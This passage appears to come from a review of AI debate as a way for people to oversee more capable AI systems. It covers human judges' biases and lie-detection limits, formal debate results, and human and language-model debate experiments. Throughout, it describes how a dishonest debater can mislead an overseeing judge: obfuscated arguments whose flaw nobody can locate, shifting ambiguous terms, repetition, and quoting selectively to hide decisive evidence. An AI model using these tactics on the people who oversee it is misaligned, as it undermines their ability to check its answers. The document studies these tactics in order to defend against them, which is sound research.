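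When evidence is short and simple and people weigh it only after seeing all of it, however, the model predicts that the first items have more influence, so speaking last may not always help. Order is also one of the easier problems to manage. If developers choose at random who speaks last, order effects still make verdicts less accurate, but they no longer favour one side, so they give an AI nothing to learn in training.

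Repetition is harder to randomise, because debaters choose what to repeat. People tend to find a statement more believable if they have encountered it before, which is called the illusory truth effect. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, asked students on three occasions, two weeks apart, how certain they were that each of 60 plausible statements was true. The students' belief in the statements that appeared every time rose, whether those statements were true or false, while their belief in the others did not change. The usual explanation is that repetition makes a statement easier to process, and people mistake this ease for a sign of truth.

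Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with more than 31,000 participants. They found signs that small studies with weak results were missing from the literature. After they corrected for this, repetition still raised belief by 0.37 standard deviations, a small but well-established effect. Repeating the gist of a statement in new words raised belief at least as much as repeating it exactly. Bowes and Fazio (2026), in *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, note that repetition can raise belief even in statements that contradict what people know, and after a delay of up to a month.

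In the meta-analysis, the effect of repetition was 0.47 standard deviations when people first read a statement passively, but only 0.10, which is not clearly different from zero, when they had to judge whether it was true on first reading. Debate judges look for falsehoods from the start, so repetition should affect them less than it affects someone scrolling through the news. This protection seems to wear off after about two days, which could matter when a judge returns to a long debate.

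A general warning that some statements might be false made no difference in the combined studies. Telling people that a particular statement was false, or that its source was unreliable, could reverse the effect, so that repeated statements seemed less true than new ones. But Ye and colleagues cite evidence that labelling a statement as disputed by fact-checkers had little effect. An opponent's objection in a debate falls somewhere between a correction and a "disputed" label. Until the judge accepts the objection, they know only that someone disputes the claim, which is true of nearly every claim in a debate.

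### Spotting a liar

The largest body of evidence suggests that people can barely tell when someone is lying, so developers probably can't rely on a person to spot deceit in a single adviser's answers. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 documents covering 24,483 judges. In a typical experiment, people see or hear strangers make short statements, usually half of them lies, and decide whether each is true. The judges were right 54 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They recognised 61 per cent of the true statements but only 47 per cent of the lies, because they tended to believe what they heard.

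Other studies of lie detection have found similar accuracy. Earlier reviews found about 57 per cent, and *The Electrocortical Signature of Successful and Unsuccessful Deception* reports 56 per cent in a later experiment where the liar and the judge sat face to face. Professional experience does not seem to help. Aamodt and Custer (2006), in *Who Can Best Catch a Liar?*, combined 108 studies and found that police officers, detectives, judges and psychologists did no better than other people. More confident people were not more accurate either. Yet in a survey reported in *Individual differences in self-reported lie detection abilities*, about 82 per cent of participants said they could detect lies.

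By these figures, people believed truthful speakers only slightly more often than liars, 61 per cent of the time compared with 53 per cent. The liars were ordinary people with little practice and often little at stake, and an AI system trained on thousands of verdicts might learn to avoid whatever gave them away. Bond and DePaulo also found that speakers who badly wanted to be believed looked more deceptive. They suggest that judges expect liars to seem tormented and so mistake an honest person's anxiety for guilt.

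Lie-detection experiments leave out most of what debate provides. The judges briefly encountered a stranger, usually had nothing to check the statement against, and had nobody to point out what was wrong with it. Their poor results are a strong reason not to rely on people's impressions of a lone adviser, as in consultancy. They are much weaker evidence on whether people can recognise a flaw that an opponent has shown them. People were better at judging lies they could hear than lies they could only see, which suggests that what a speaker says is more informative than how the speaker looks.

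### Judging other people's reasoning

Mercier and Sperber's argumentative theory of reasoning gives grounds for more optimism. In their view, human reasoning evolved for producing arguments to persuade others and for evaluating the arguments others produce. People who reason alone tend to collect support for what they already think and accept weak reasons for it, which makes them poor at finding the truth. This may do little harm in a discussion, where other people have their own motives to look for faults. If people assess others' arguments better than they produce their own, debate uses the stronger of the two abilities.

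In the Wason selection task, most people overlook a card that could disprove the rule they are testing. A common version shows four cards, E, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other, and people must choose the cards they need to turn over to find out whether it is true. Most choose E, or E and 4. The correct answer is E and 7, because an odd number on the back of the E or a vowel on the back of the 7 would break the rule. The 4 doesn't need to be turned over because any letter on its back would fit the rule.

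Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso (2024), in *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning*, review three comparisons of people working alone and in groups. In the first, 9 per cent answered correctly alone and 70 per cent in groups. The corresponding figures were 9 and 50 per cent in the second, and 20 and 63 per cent in the third. The groups did well because members exchanged reasons, and the researchers found little sign that people were only imitating each other or giving in to pressure. Both competition and cooperation between members improved results. The finding on competition is encouraging for debate, since debaters compete.

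Persuasion by one correct member cannot explain all of the improvement. If 10 per cent of people find the answer alone, a random group of five includes at least one such person only 41 per cent of the time. A group success rate of 70 per cent therefore suggests that some groups found the answer when none of their members would have found it alone. *Due deference to denialism*, a philosophical paper on why people reject scientific findings, likewise states that groups do significantly better than their best member under some conditions. *Thinking together*, a 2026 paper on fake news, lists other tasks that group discussion has improved, including medical diagnosis, forecasting and lie detection.

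Critics can object that the Wason task is unusually favourable. *The potential for effective reasoning guides children's preference for small group discussion* summarises research finding that one correct person can win over a mistaken majority when the members share a way to prove an answer right or wrong. The strength of the argument persuades the majority more than the correct person's confidence does. The Wason task allows such proof because anyone can imagine turning over the 7 and finding a vowel. Many of the questions that people would want AI to answer do not allow it. No single observation settles whether an economic policy will work, and a group discussing it may follow its most persuasive member even if that member is wrong.

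The theory also has to explain belief bias and biased assimilation, since both are errors in judging other people's arguments and evidence. Its defenders can reply that people examine others' claims most carefully when they disagree with them. That fits the syllogism results fairly well, but it means that judges don't examine a false claim carefully when it agrees with what they already think.

Massolo and colleagues tested whether discussion solves this problem. They gave eight syllogisms to 239 Argentinian students, who worked either alone or in groups of three to five that had to agree on an answer. Groups did better on valid arguments, including those with unbelievable conclusions, where they averaged 1.37 correct out of 2, compared with 1.05 for individuals. They did worse on invalid arguments with believable conclusions, averaging 0.99 compared with 1.22. In a second study, 115 students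 answered alone, then in groups, then alone again. The groups again did better on valid arguments but no better on invalid ones.

Syllogisms, like the Wason task, have demonstrably correct answers, so having a demonstration available is not enough for a group to get the answer right. Someone has to look for the demonstration, and perhaps nobody does when every member of the group believes the conclusion. Debate has an advantage here because it assigns a debater to attack the conclusion regardless of what anyone believes. The Argentinian groups had no such member, so their results don't show whether one would have helped.

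### Juries and trained judges

Courts have relied for centuries on something like debate, in which two sides argue for opposite conclusions before people who often lack the knowledge to assess the evidence themselves. Researchers can rarely check real verdicts against an independent answer, so psychologists write imaginary trials and vary the quality of the scientific evidence in them. Ideally, an opposing expert or a good cross-examination would lead mock jurors to discount weak evidence and keep trusting sound evidence, but it risks making them sceptical of experts in general.

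Researchers gave mock jurors a written trial transcript and varied the quality of the defence expert's methods. The prosecution called either no expert, an expert who gave standard opposing testimony, or an expert who criticised the methods directly. Jurors who read opposing testimony trusted all the expert testimony less. They also returned more guilty verdicts, whether or not the defence expert's evidence was valid. They were no better at telling valid evidence from invalid when the opposing expert explained what was wrong with the methods. This is a problem for debate, which relies on judges responding to a specific criticism when it is correct.

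A later experiment with 155 mock jurors had more encouraging results. The jurors considered a sexual assault trial that included invalid testimony about hair comparison. Those who heard a defence expert explain the limits of this testimony gave more not guilty verdicts, whereas instructions from the judge had no effect. But all the jurors heard invalid testimony, so the experiment could not show whether the defence expert would also have made them distrust good forensic evidence.

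*Individual versus group decision making* reports clearer benefits from cross-examination. In the mock trial, two experts presented scientific evidence of differing quality, and the researchers counted a verdict as accurate if it agreed with the better evidence. Cross-examination that exposed flaws in the weak expert's evidence made jurors more sensitive to the difference, partly by making their deliberation more productive. Earlier experiments had conflicting results, and the paper suggests that some found no benefit because their jurors never deliberated. If that is right, the less favourable results may be more relevant to debate, since a debate judge normally decides alone.

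Debate judges might do better than jurors because disagreement between debaters is not in itself evidence that the answer is uncertain. A juror who hears two human experts contradict each other may reasonably conclude that the science is unsettled, but debate rules usually guarantee disagreement, even on a question with an obvious answer. Experimenters can explain this to judges, although it is unclear how many would act on it. A judge who became equally sceptical of both debaters would have to rely on their prior beliefs.

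Trial judges, despite their legal training, often make mistakes on problems where the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In *Blinking on the Bench*, Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2007) gave judges the Cognitive Reflection Test, which consists of three short problems of this kind. In the best-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. According to the ABA Journal, a magazine for American lawyers, 15 per cent of the judges solved all three problems and 31 per cent solved none. They scored below Harvard students but above University of Michigan students, so they were not unusually careless.

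ABA Journal's *Judges Flunk Story Problem Test, Showing Intuitive Decision-Making* adds that the researchers found judges relying on intuition when they awarded damages and when they assessed liability from statistics. Absurd settlement demands and unrelated limits on damages also influenced them. These errors are more worrying for debate than the test scores because they are harder to correct. An opponent can quickly show a judge that the ball doesn't cost ten cents, since the bat would then cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20, but has no such proof for a judge whose award is too high because of a number they heard earlier.

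## Whether it is harder to lie than to refute a lie

Debate works only if an able opponent can refute most false answers as simply as one can refute the ten-cent answer to the bat-and-ball problem. Theorists have tried to establish when this is possible, usually by replacing the human judge with an idealised one, and a team at OpenAI has tested debate with people.

### Narrowing a dispute to one step

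Suppose a judge can add two numbers but no more, and wants the sum of 3, 8, 5, 1, 2, 6, 4 and 7. The true total is 36, but a dishonest debater says it is 38. This debater must support any total by giving subtotals for the two halves, and the opponent chooses which subtotal to dispute.

| Numbers | Dishonest debater's total | True total |
|---|---|---|
| All eight | 38 | 36 |
| 3, 8, 5, 1 | 17 | 17 |
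| 2, 6, 4, 7 | 21 (disputed) | 19 |
| 2, 6 | 8 | 8 |
| 4, 7 | 13 (disputed) | 11 |

The opponent disputes 21 and then 13, and the judge adds 4 and 7 and gets 11. Wherever the liar puts the error, the opponent always has a false subtotal to dispute, because two correct subtotals can't add up to a wrong total. The judge learns that the case for 38 included a false number, but not that the sum is 36. That is enough for training, because a debater who opens with 36 never has to defend a false subtotal. A list of a million numbers would take only about twenty rounds, since each round halves it.

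The rule about subtotals is essential. If the judge simply voted for the more plausible total, the liar would have no reason to give subtotals, since they only provide more to attack.

In the 2018 debate proposal, Irving and colleagues use the same halving to count the prime numbers below some huge number, where the judge can test any one number but could never test them all. To state the general result, they replace the person with an algorithm, H, that runs in polynomial time. This means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. The questions H can answer alone form the class P. If one AI system proposes an answer and H only checks it, H can settle the questions in a class called NP, which computer scientists believe is larger. In a debate of two statements, the first debater can win if

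∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1.

In words, the first debater can make some statement x about the question q that leads H to rule for them, whatever the opponent replies (y). Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula and lets H settle harder questions. If the number of statements can also grow polynomially, debate between optimal players can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is working out who should win a game of Go with a limited number of moves.

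This result assumes that H makes no mistakes at the last step and that the debaters have unlimited computing power. In the example, the judge must add 4 and 7 correctly, accept that one false subtotal loses the whole debate, and rely on undisputed subtotals they never checked. Irving and colleagues call the result only an analogy.

They also describe a kind of falsehood that halving cannot expose. A debater forecasting an epidemic, in which chance plays a part every day, could choose a plausible but unlucky outcome for each day and arrive at a final result that is almost impossible. The forecast would be badly misleading, but an opponent could not show that any single day's outcome was wrong.

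In a small experiment with images of handwritten digits, the judge was a computer program that saw only six pixels of each image. It identified 59.4 per cent of the digits when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won for 88.9 per cent of the images if the liar had to commit to a false digit in advance, and 74.4 per cent otherwise. The successful lies were concentrated on a few digits, such as passing off a 5 as an 8. Irving and colleagues think this was probably because the debaters could reveal only bright pixels, so the honest one could not point to the dark gap that rules out an 8.

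### A judge with limited patience

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, formally model when the truth wins. They define a debate as truth-promoting if the winning answer is close to the true one whenever both debaters play as well as possible. In their simplest version, the world, w, is a long list of features, and the question asks for a number f(w) between 0 and 1, such as the probability of a claim given all the features. Both debaters know every feature, while the judge knows only how likely each combination of features is.

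The debaters first give their answers, a₁ and a₂. They then take turns revealing features, N each, and the judge updates by the rules of probability to a final estimate, f̂. The first debater's score is

|f̂ − a₂| − |f̂ − a₁|,

and the second's is the negative of this. Debaters therefore do best by giving the answer closest to what the judge will end up believing. Kovařík and Carey leave out lies about the features themselves, because the opponent could point out such a lie and the judge could check it.

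Under these rules, the truth wins if the answer depends on at most N features, because either debater can reveal all of them without the other's help. It can lose if the answer depends on more features than the debaters can reveal. Suppose that fifty independent facts each double the odds that a claim is true, and three others each divide the odds by four. Anyone who weighed all the evidence would be practically certain of the claim. But if each debater can reveal only three facts, a judge who starts at even odds ends at odds of 2³/4³, or one to eight, which is a probability of about 11 per cent. Both debaters' best opening answer is therefore 11 per cent, even though they know the claim is almost certainly true.

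Other questions give the judge no information about the answer until all the evidence is revealed. If the question is whether an odd number of a hundred tossed coins landed heads, the judge's estimate stays at 50 per cent until the debaters have revealed every coin. Kovařík and Carey argue that even this simple game gives debaters reasons to confuse the judge, or to stall to avoid losing.

The judge in the model starts with accurate beliefs and updates them correctly. Kovařík and Carey do not analyse human judges in detail, but suggest treating the judge as part of the rules of the game. On that view, a biased judge changes the game and its best answer. If the evidence that debaters can show multiplies the odds of a claim by four, a judge who correctly starts at even odds ends at 80 per cent, while one who wrongly starts at odds of one to nine ends at 31 per cent, so both debaters do best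 by answering 31 per cent. The bias does no harm if the revealed features settle the question, as when a single counterexample refutes a general claim, however firmly the judge believed it.

### Debates between people at OpenAI

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI tested debate with human debaters and judges. *Writeup*, the team's account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates in which two people who understood a question well argued before a judge who did not. One debater defended the right answer and the other a clearly worse one. After trying several tasks, the team settled on problems from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful thought but little mathematics. One problem is to work out what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The team wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90 per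 cent of the time after at most ten minutes.

The early debates had few rules and did not work reliably, even when intelligent, motivated judges could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate. The honest debater often could not keep the discussion on the weak part of the false argument. The liar would ignore a question, pretend not to understand it or ask one in return. Some liars broke the problem down incorrectly and then made claims that were all true but led to the wrong answer.

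The team therefore added rounds that work like the subtotals. Each debater supports their position with a few short claims, the other objects, and the next round is about one of the disputed objections. The judge decides the whole debate on the last, narrowest round. This made it harder to change the subject, but liars could still exploit ambiguity. In one debate about an iceberg with air trapped inside it, the liar argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills over. The liar switched between two meanings of "the iceberg" depending on which part of this argument the other debater attacked. If it means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but water need not spill over. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase in displacement would make water spill over, but the displacement does not increase.

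Judges could not simply penalise ambiguity, because the 250-character limit on arguments made honest debaters ambiguous too. Honest debaters could explain the trick within that limit, but doing so did not work reliably.

The team responded by adding cross-examination. A debater may question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate, before the opponent knew which part of the argument would be attacked. In the iceberg debate, the honest side would ask whether "the iceberg" included the air. If the copy gives a definite answer, the honest side attacks whichever step is false on that reading. If different copies give different answers, the honest side can quote the contradiction to the judge. With AI systems, developers can do this by running the same model without the later part of the conversation. People can't be copied, so one version of the rules had human debaters go back and replay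 the debate when an answer seemed to have changed.

In theory, cross-examination extends the problems debate can solve from PSPACE to a larger class called NEXP. Barnes and colleagues found it promising in practice, but they based this on several examples rather than a measured rate of correct verdicts. The judge still has to recognise when two answers conflict in a way that matters. Under the rules, judges also had to assume that at least one debater was completely honest, so good evidence of a lie would decide the debate. The judge then doesn't have to weigh the two arguments as wholes. The assumption is false if both debaters are lying, but the team argued that honesty would still be the best strategy as long as it beat every lie more than half the time.

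### Flaws that nobody can find

Another problem appeared in a debate about which of two pipes would squirt water farther. Elizabeth Barnes argued both sides. She believed that without friction both pipes had to squirt equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. For the dishonest side, she used Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue that one pipe would squirt farther. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure that this argument was wrong, but could not say where. Under the rules, an argument that the opponent could not fault counted as correct.

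Barnes and colleagues wanted a method that would still work on subjects the judge did not understand. So they did not want the verdict to depend on whether the judge found the point about perpetual motion more convincing, because a layperson would have to compare two whole arguments in physics.

Researchers call this kind of false argument an obfuscated argument. It is so large that no one can find its flaw, even knowing that there is one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a number that is the product of two very large primes. A computer can quickly show that the number is not prime, but finding its factors could take impossibly long. A liar says that the number is prime, divides the smaller numbers into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Both debaters know that at least one of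 these claims is false, but neither knows which. The opponent picks a range to challenge, and the liar divides it into ten again. If one range in ten contains a factor at each of six divisions, an opponent who guesses has a one-in-a-million chance of reaching the factor.

The eight-number example avoids this problem because the opponent can add up each half and see which subtotal is false. The original complexity model avoids it because its debaters have unlimited computing power. With realistic debaters, the first premise of the argument for debate is false for some questions. Better judges would not help with these questions, because the dispute never reaches the false step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that obfuscation arose in the human experiments without anyone planning it, and they suspect that debaters will often come to use it during training.

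### Making the whole argument visible

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) propose one solution in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. One debater writes out the complete argument in steps that a person could check. The other points to a mistake, and the person checks only that step. The honest side needs little more computation than it would take to solve the problem, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. If the judgements have definite answers, the number people have to make stays the same however long the argument is. A liar claiming that a large number is prime would have to write out a check of every possible factor, which would be far too long.

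The method therefore works only where a debater can write out the whole argument and a patient enough person could check all of it. This restriction is serious because debate's original appeal was that nobody would need to produce the whole argument.

A second version allows for questions on which people disagree. Suppose a debater reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn leaves one out because its methods are flawed. The debater must estimate what share of people would agree that the study has a clear flaw. If the estimate is three quarters and the opponent disputes it, raters look at the study, and the debater wins if the share who agree is close enough to three quarters. The more a small shift in people's opinions could change the final conclusion, the more of these judgements are needed. When a step involves chance, the two debaters generate the random number together,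 so neither can choose a run of convenient outcomes as in the epidemic forecast.

Both versions take human judgement as the standard of correctness. If three quarters of people wrongly see a flaw in a sound study, a debater who predicts this is following the rules. Brown-Cohen and colleagues let people's answers vary at random, but leave open what happens when people are wrong about some questions.

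In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) use the same idea to work out how little a judge has to read. One debater writes out every step of a computation, and the other names the step that is wrong. If there are s simple steps, the judge needs to read at most about log₂(s) + 3 binary digits, or about 23 for a million steps. Most of these digits identify the disputed step, and the last three are its result and its two inputs. The paper proves more generally that for any problem debate can efficiently settle, it is enough for the judge to read a number of digits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length.

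This is encouraging for judges who can hold only a few statements in mind. But the proof again gives the debaters unlimited computing power, so it does not solve the problem of obfuscation. It also assumes that the judge checks the step without error. Since the verdict depends on a few digits, misreading one can reverse it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list debaters with limited computing power and questions about human values among the open problems.

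### Arguments that survive a few mistakes

In prover-estimator debate, the method in the 2025 paper, one debater, the prover, splits a claim into parts. The other, the estimator, says how likely each part is to be true, but does not have to find the flaw. The prover then chooses a part and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part. The prover gains by correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's error, and a human judges the final part.

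Suppose that one of ten parts is false and neither debater knows which. The estimator can give each part a 10 per cent chance of being the false one and still say that the claim as a whole is false. The prover has no better information, so it can't reliably find a probability to correct. The estimator can therefore defeat the obfuscated argument without locating its flaw. This takes a moderate amount of extra computation, which rises steeply with the number of parts, so the prover can use only a few at a time.

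But some true arguments look the same. If a proof has ten necessary steps and the estimator cannot check them, the estimator may doubt it just as much. Honest provers therefore need an argument that a few mistakes would not overturn. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if, whenever each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing, so a smaller ρ means a sturdier argument. If two thirds of studies find that a drug works, a quarter of those studies would have to be wrong before the majority changed, which gives ρ = 4. If a proof has a hundred steps and all of them must be right, ρ = 100.

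The proof first published in 2025 had an error in its definition of stability, which three later co-authors found and corrected. In the corrected version, the guarantee against dishonest provers holds even for unstable arguments, but the method may reject true answers when the arguments for them are unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because they think people should distrust an argument that depends on many rough judgements being precise. Their guarantee covers average rewards over many questions, so it does not ensure that each debate ends correctly. They also leave systematic human errors to later methods.

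*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler method for the same kind of argument, with a guarantee that applies to every question. If the opponent shows that an argument is too sensitive to small mistakes, the argument loses. Otherwise, the opponent examines a part chosen at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument. Suppose that a claim is true if most of 99 papers are sound and support it, and a debater says that 66 do. If the claim is false, the debater must be wrong about at least a quarter of those 66, so a single random check has at least a one-in-four chance of finding a false statement. If the debater says that only 50 do, the rules reject the argument, because one false statement could change the conclusion and the opponent might have to check all 50 papers to find it.

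Checking a paper may mean splitting that question into parts too. Three levels of 99 parts each produce 970,299 items at the bottom, but if ρ is 4 at every level, a single debate still has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching the liar. Running about 190 debates would catch the liar with 95 per cent probability.

Li and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box, asking people for verdicts without using any knowledge of how they reach them. True but delicate arguments may therefore stay out of reach unless researchers can use such knowledge. Li and colleagues doubt that anyone could "read the code" of human judgement as one can read a program, but they leave open whether partial knowledge would help.

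Their guarantee also assumes that the person judges the final item correctly. Suppose people get 1 per cent of these verdicts wrong at random. In the three-level example, an honest debater would lose 1 per cent of debates, and a liar with a 1 in 64 chance of reaching a false item would lose about 2.5 per cent. The difference would still show over enough debates, but not if the liar can choose false items that people consistently accept as true.

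## Judges who lack the facts that the debaters have

These proofs also assume that a judge who reaches the false statement will see that it is false. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers tested this assumption on people by giving debaters a story that the judges could only skim or not read at all. Two experiments found that debate did not help the judges, and two later ones found that it did. The reasons the results changed suggest which kinds of flaw people can recognise and which they may miss.

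### Debating a story the judge has not read

All four experiments used questions from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test about long texts, mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Judges chose between the right answer and a tempting wrong one. Because the stories are fiction, judges could not rely on what they already knew. One question asks about the main concern of an alien ship that has trapped some humans. The right answer is delivering them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one is delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. Both sides quoted the ship's remark that its masters would be displeased if the humans arrived damaged. The story never mentions bounty hunters, but a judge who has not read it has to rely on someone else to know that.

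Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, ran the first experiment. They hired 14 experienced writers to argue for one answer or the other in up to 500 characters, with one to three quotations from the story. Then 194 crowdworkers had 90 seconds to choose an answer. They could always look through the story, and depending on the condition they also saw the quotations, with or without the arguments. About half the questions had wrong answers that had tempted both hurried and careful readers. On these, workers were right 68 per cent of the time with the story alone, 73 per cent with the quotations, and 72 per cent with the quotations and arguments. On the other questions, too, accuracy was highest with quotations but no arguments. Workers did not report their confidence, so the experiment did not measure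 calibration.

Each writer had argued without seeing the other side's argument, so nobody had pointed out the flaws in the false one. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, therefore added a round of counter-arguments. The judges were 16 freelancers, the better-performing half of a pilot group of 32. They had up to five minutes for each judgement and could abstain. With arguments and counter-arguments, they were right 72 per cent of the time and wrong 21 per cent, compared with 75 per cent and 17.5 per cent when they saw only the story and quotations. Judges did worse with the arguments, though the difference was not statistically significant, and they were more often confidently wrong. When the researchers changed the rewards so that judges did better to abstain unless they were at least 75 per cent sure,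 the share of wrong answers fell to about 13 per cent, with or without arguments.

Michael and colleagues obtained the first positive result in 2023. Their 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. The judge never saw the story. Debaters could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation that the software marked as genuine. After every round, the judge reported how likely each answer was and could ask questions or end the debate. There was no time limit, but each extra round slightly reduced the judge's score.

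Judges were right in 84 per cent of 154 debates and 74 per cent of 96 consultancies. Debates averaged 2.7 rounds and consultancies 4.0. The average difference between judges' confidence and their accuracy was 11 percentage points in debate and 17 in consultancy. Debate judges tended to be too cautious when they were less than 90 per cent sure and too confident above that. When they reported at least 95 per cent confidence, they were right 88 per cent of the time. The researchers introduced consultancy only partway through, and the participants changed over the months, which weakens the comparison.

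When GPT-4, then a leading model, replaced the human debaters, judges were right 78 per cent of the time in debate and 80 per cent in consultancy. The following year, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* reported success with AI debaters. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second model picked the one most likely to persuade a judge. The researchers hired 30 people to judge, trained them on easier questions, and kept the 21 who explained their verdicts well and tended to agree with the others. Each judge answered 47 questions over four weeks. Each debate had three rounds and at most 900 words.

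Judges were right in 88 per cent of debates and 78 per cent of consultancies. People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60 per cent of the time. Letting judges question the debaters did not affect accuracy. Judges were better calibrated in debate than in consultancy, and in debate they erred on the side of caution. If developers had thrown out every verdict from the non-interactive debates in which the judge was less than 75 per cent confident, they would have kept 65 per cent of the verdicts, and 94 per cent of those were right.

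### Why the later experiments succeeded

Several things changed between the 2022 and 2023 experiments, and no experiment varied them one at a time with human judges. Michael and colleagues suspect that judges in the earlier experiments learned so much from skimming the story that they paid little attention to the arguments. Their own judges had only the arguments. This is also closer to the situation debate is meant for, in which the judge cannot look up the answer.

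Another explanation is that the later debates were longer. A debater who might have to defend a claim in the next round has more reason not to lie, and an honest opponent has more time to object. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, judges who had stopped after one round gave a quarter of the wrong debate verdicts, but that is only about six debates. Experiments with model judges also give little support to this explanation. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that model judges were equally accurate after one turn and two. In the 2024 experiment with AI debaters, model judges did best after one or two rounds, and weaker ones got worse after that.

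The debaters' skill seems to have mattered more. GPT-4 was a poor debater in 2023. About 35 per cent of the text it quoted had already appeared in the same debate, compared with 3 per cent for human debaters, and judges thought it engaged less with its opponent's arguments. Human judges' accuracy in debate fell in 2024 when the researchers replaced GPT-4 Turbo with the weaker Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5. But skill does not easily explain the failures of 2022, because reviewers gave the arguments in the two-turn experiment more than seven out of ten on average, and rated those for the right answer higher than those for the wrong one.

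Experienced judges may have helped too. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, the better half of the judges were right in at least 90 per cent of human debates. But the two-turn experiment had also selected its best judges, and the crowdworkers in the one-turn experiment improved by only about four percentage points between their first ten tasks and their last ten.

Parrish and colleagues compared debate with showing judges the same quotations without the arguments. The two later experiments instead compared it with consultancy, which is easier to beat. Neither tested human judges on quotations alone, so their results are compatible with the earlier finding that quotations help and arguments add little.

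### How much the quotations contribute

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, object that verified quotations, rather than argument, may account for most of the judges' accuracy on QuALITY. They doubt that people supervising very capable AI systems would have a comparable tool. If a debater can prove that a sentence appears in the story, the judge can rely on it without trusting either debater, but a debate over a new scientific theory may contain nothing the judge can rely on in that way.

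The best evidence for the objection comes from the 2024 experiment. The researchers gave a model judge the debaters' quotations, their arguments, or both. It was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone, because free text made it easier to defend the wrong answer. Human judges seem to have relied on quotations too. Of the 16 who answered a survey, 81 per cent said they mostly used quotations to decide. The researchers say that without verification, a debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story.

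Genuine quotations did not protect judges from a dishonest consultant. Michael and colleagues' consultants quoted an average of 402 characters per round, compared with 362 for debaters, and revealed 5.8 per cent of the story, compared with 3.5 per cent. Judges still did worse with consultants than with debaters. In about half of the wrong consultancy verdicts, the judge had failed to get the decisive evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In the 2024 experiment, the share was 74 per cent. A consultant can quote accurately and still leave out the passage that would prove them wrong, which an opponent in a debate would have a strong incentive to find.

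So competition between the debaters probably helped, even if their prose did not. It gave the judge evidence that one side wanted to hide. This supports the second premise for flaws that a short passage can expose. It supports the premise less strongly for flaws that a judge can see only by following a chain of reasoning or noticing that something is missing from the whole story, as with the bounty hunters. For 26 per cent of the wrong debate verdicts in the 2024 experiment, reviewers noted that the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations.

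The stories also gave judges little reason to favour either answer. In 91 per cent of Michael and colleagues' debates, the judge initially gave each answer a 45 to 55 per cent chance of being correct, which would be unusual in a debate on contested facts.

### Whether consultancy is a fair comparison

Kenton and colleagues argue that consultancy is probably too weak a baseline, because the adviser has to defend the wrong answer half the time. The judge also hears only one side, so debate could outperform consultancy simply by presenting both, even if the debaters never answered each other.

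*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* separates these effects, again on reading comprehension but with a model as judge. In double consultancy, the judge reads arguments from two consultants who defend opposite answers and don't respond to each other. In ensembled consultancy, the judge assesses the two consultants separately and the researchers combine the results. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts.

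| Method | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 82.5 | 65.7 |
| Double consultancy | 82.2 | 62.0 |
| Ensembled consultancy | 79.2 | 59.3 |
| Single consultancy | 73.5 | 56.7 |

Debate beat ordinary consultancy by nine percentage points on both easy and hard questions. On easy questions, showing the judge both sides was enough to produce nearly all of that gain. On hard questions, it produced 5.3 points, and the other 3.7 may have come from the debaters' replies to each other. If human judges respond similarly, debate's ten-point advantages in the human experiments may come mostly from hearing two sides instead of one.

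In 2024 the researcher Fabien Roger proposed a different baseline, open consultancy, in which the adviser chooses which answer to defend. This is closer to how people use an ordinary AI system, which usually gives the answer it rates as correct. Kenton and colleagues, using AI models as judges, compared it with open debate, in which one debater chooses an answer and the other has to oppose it. When the judge could not see the source text, the adviser chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time, and judges were more accurate overall in open consultancy than in open debate.

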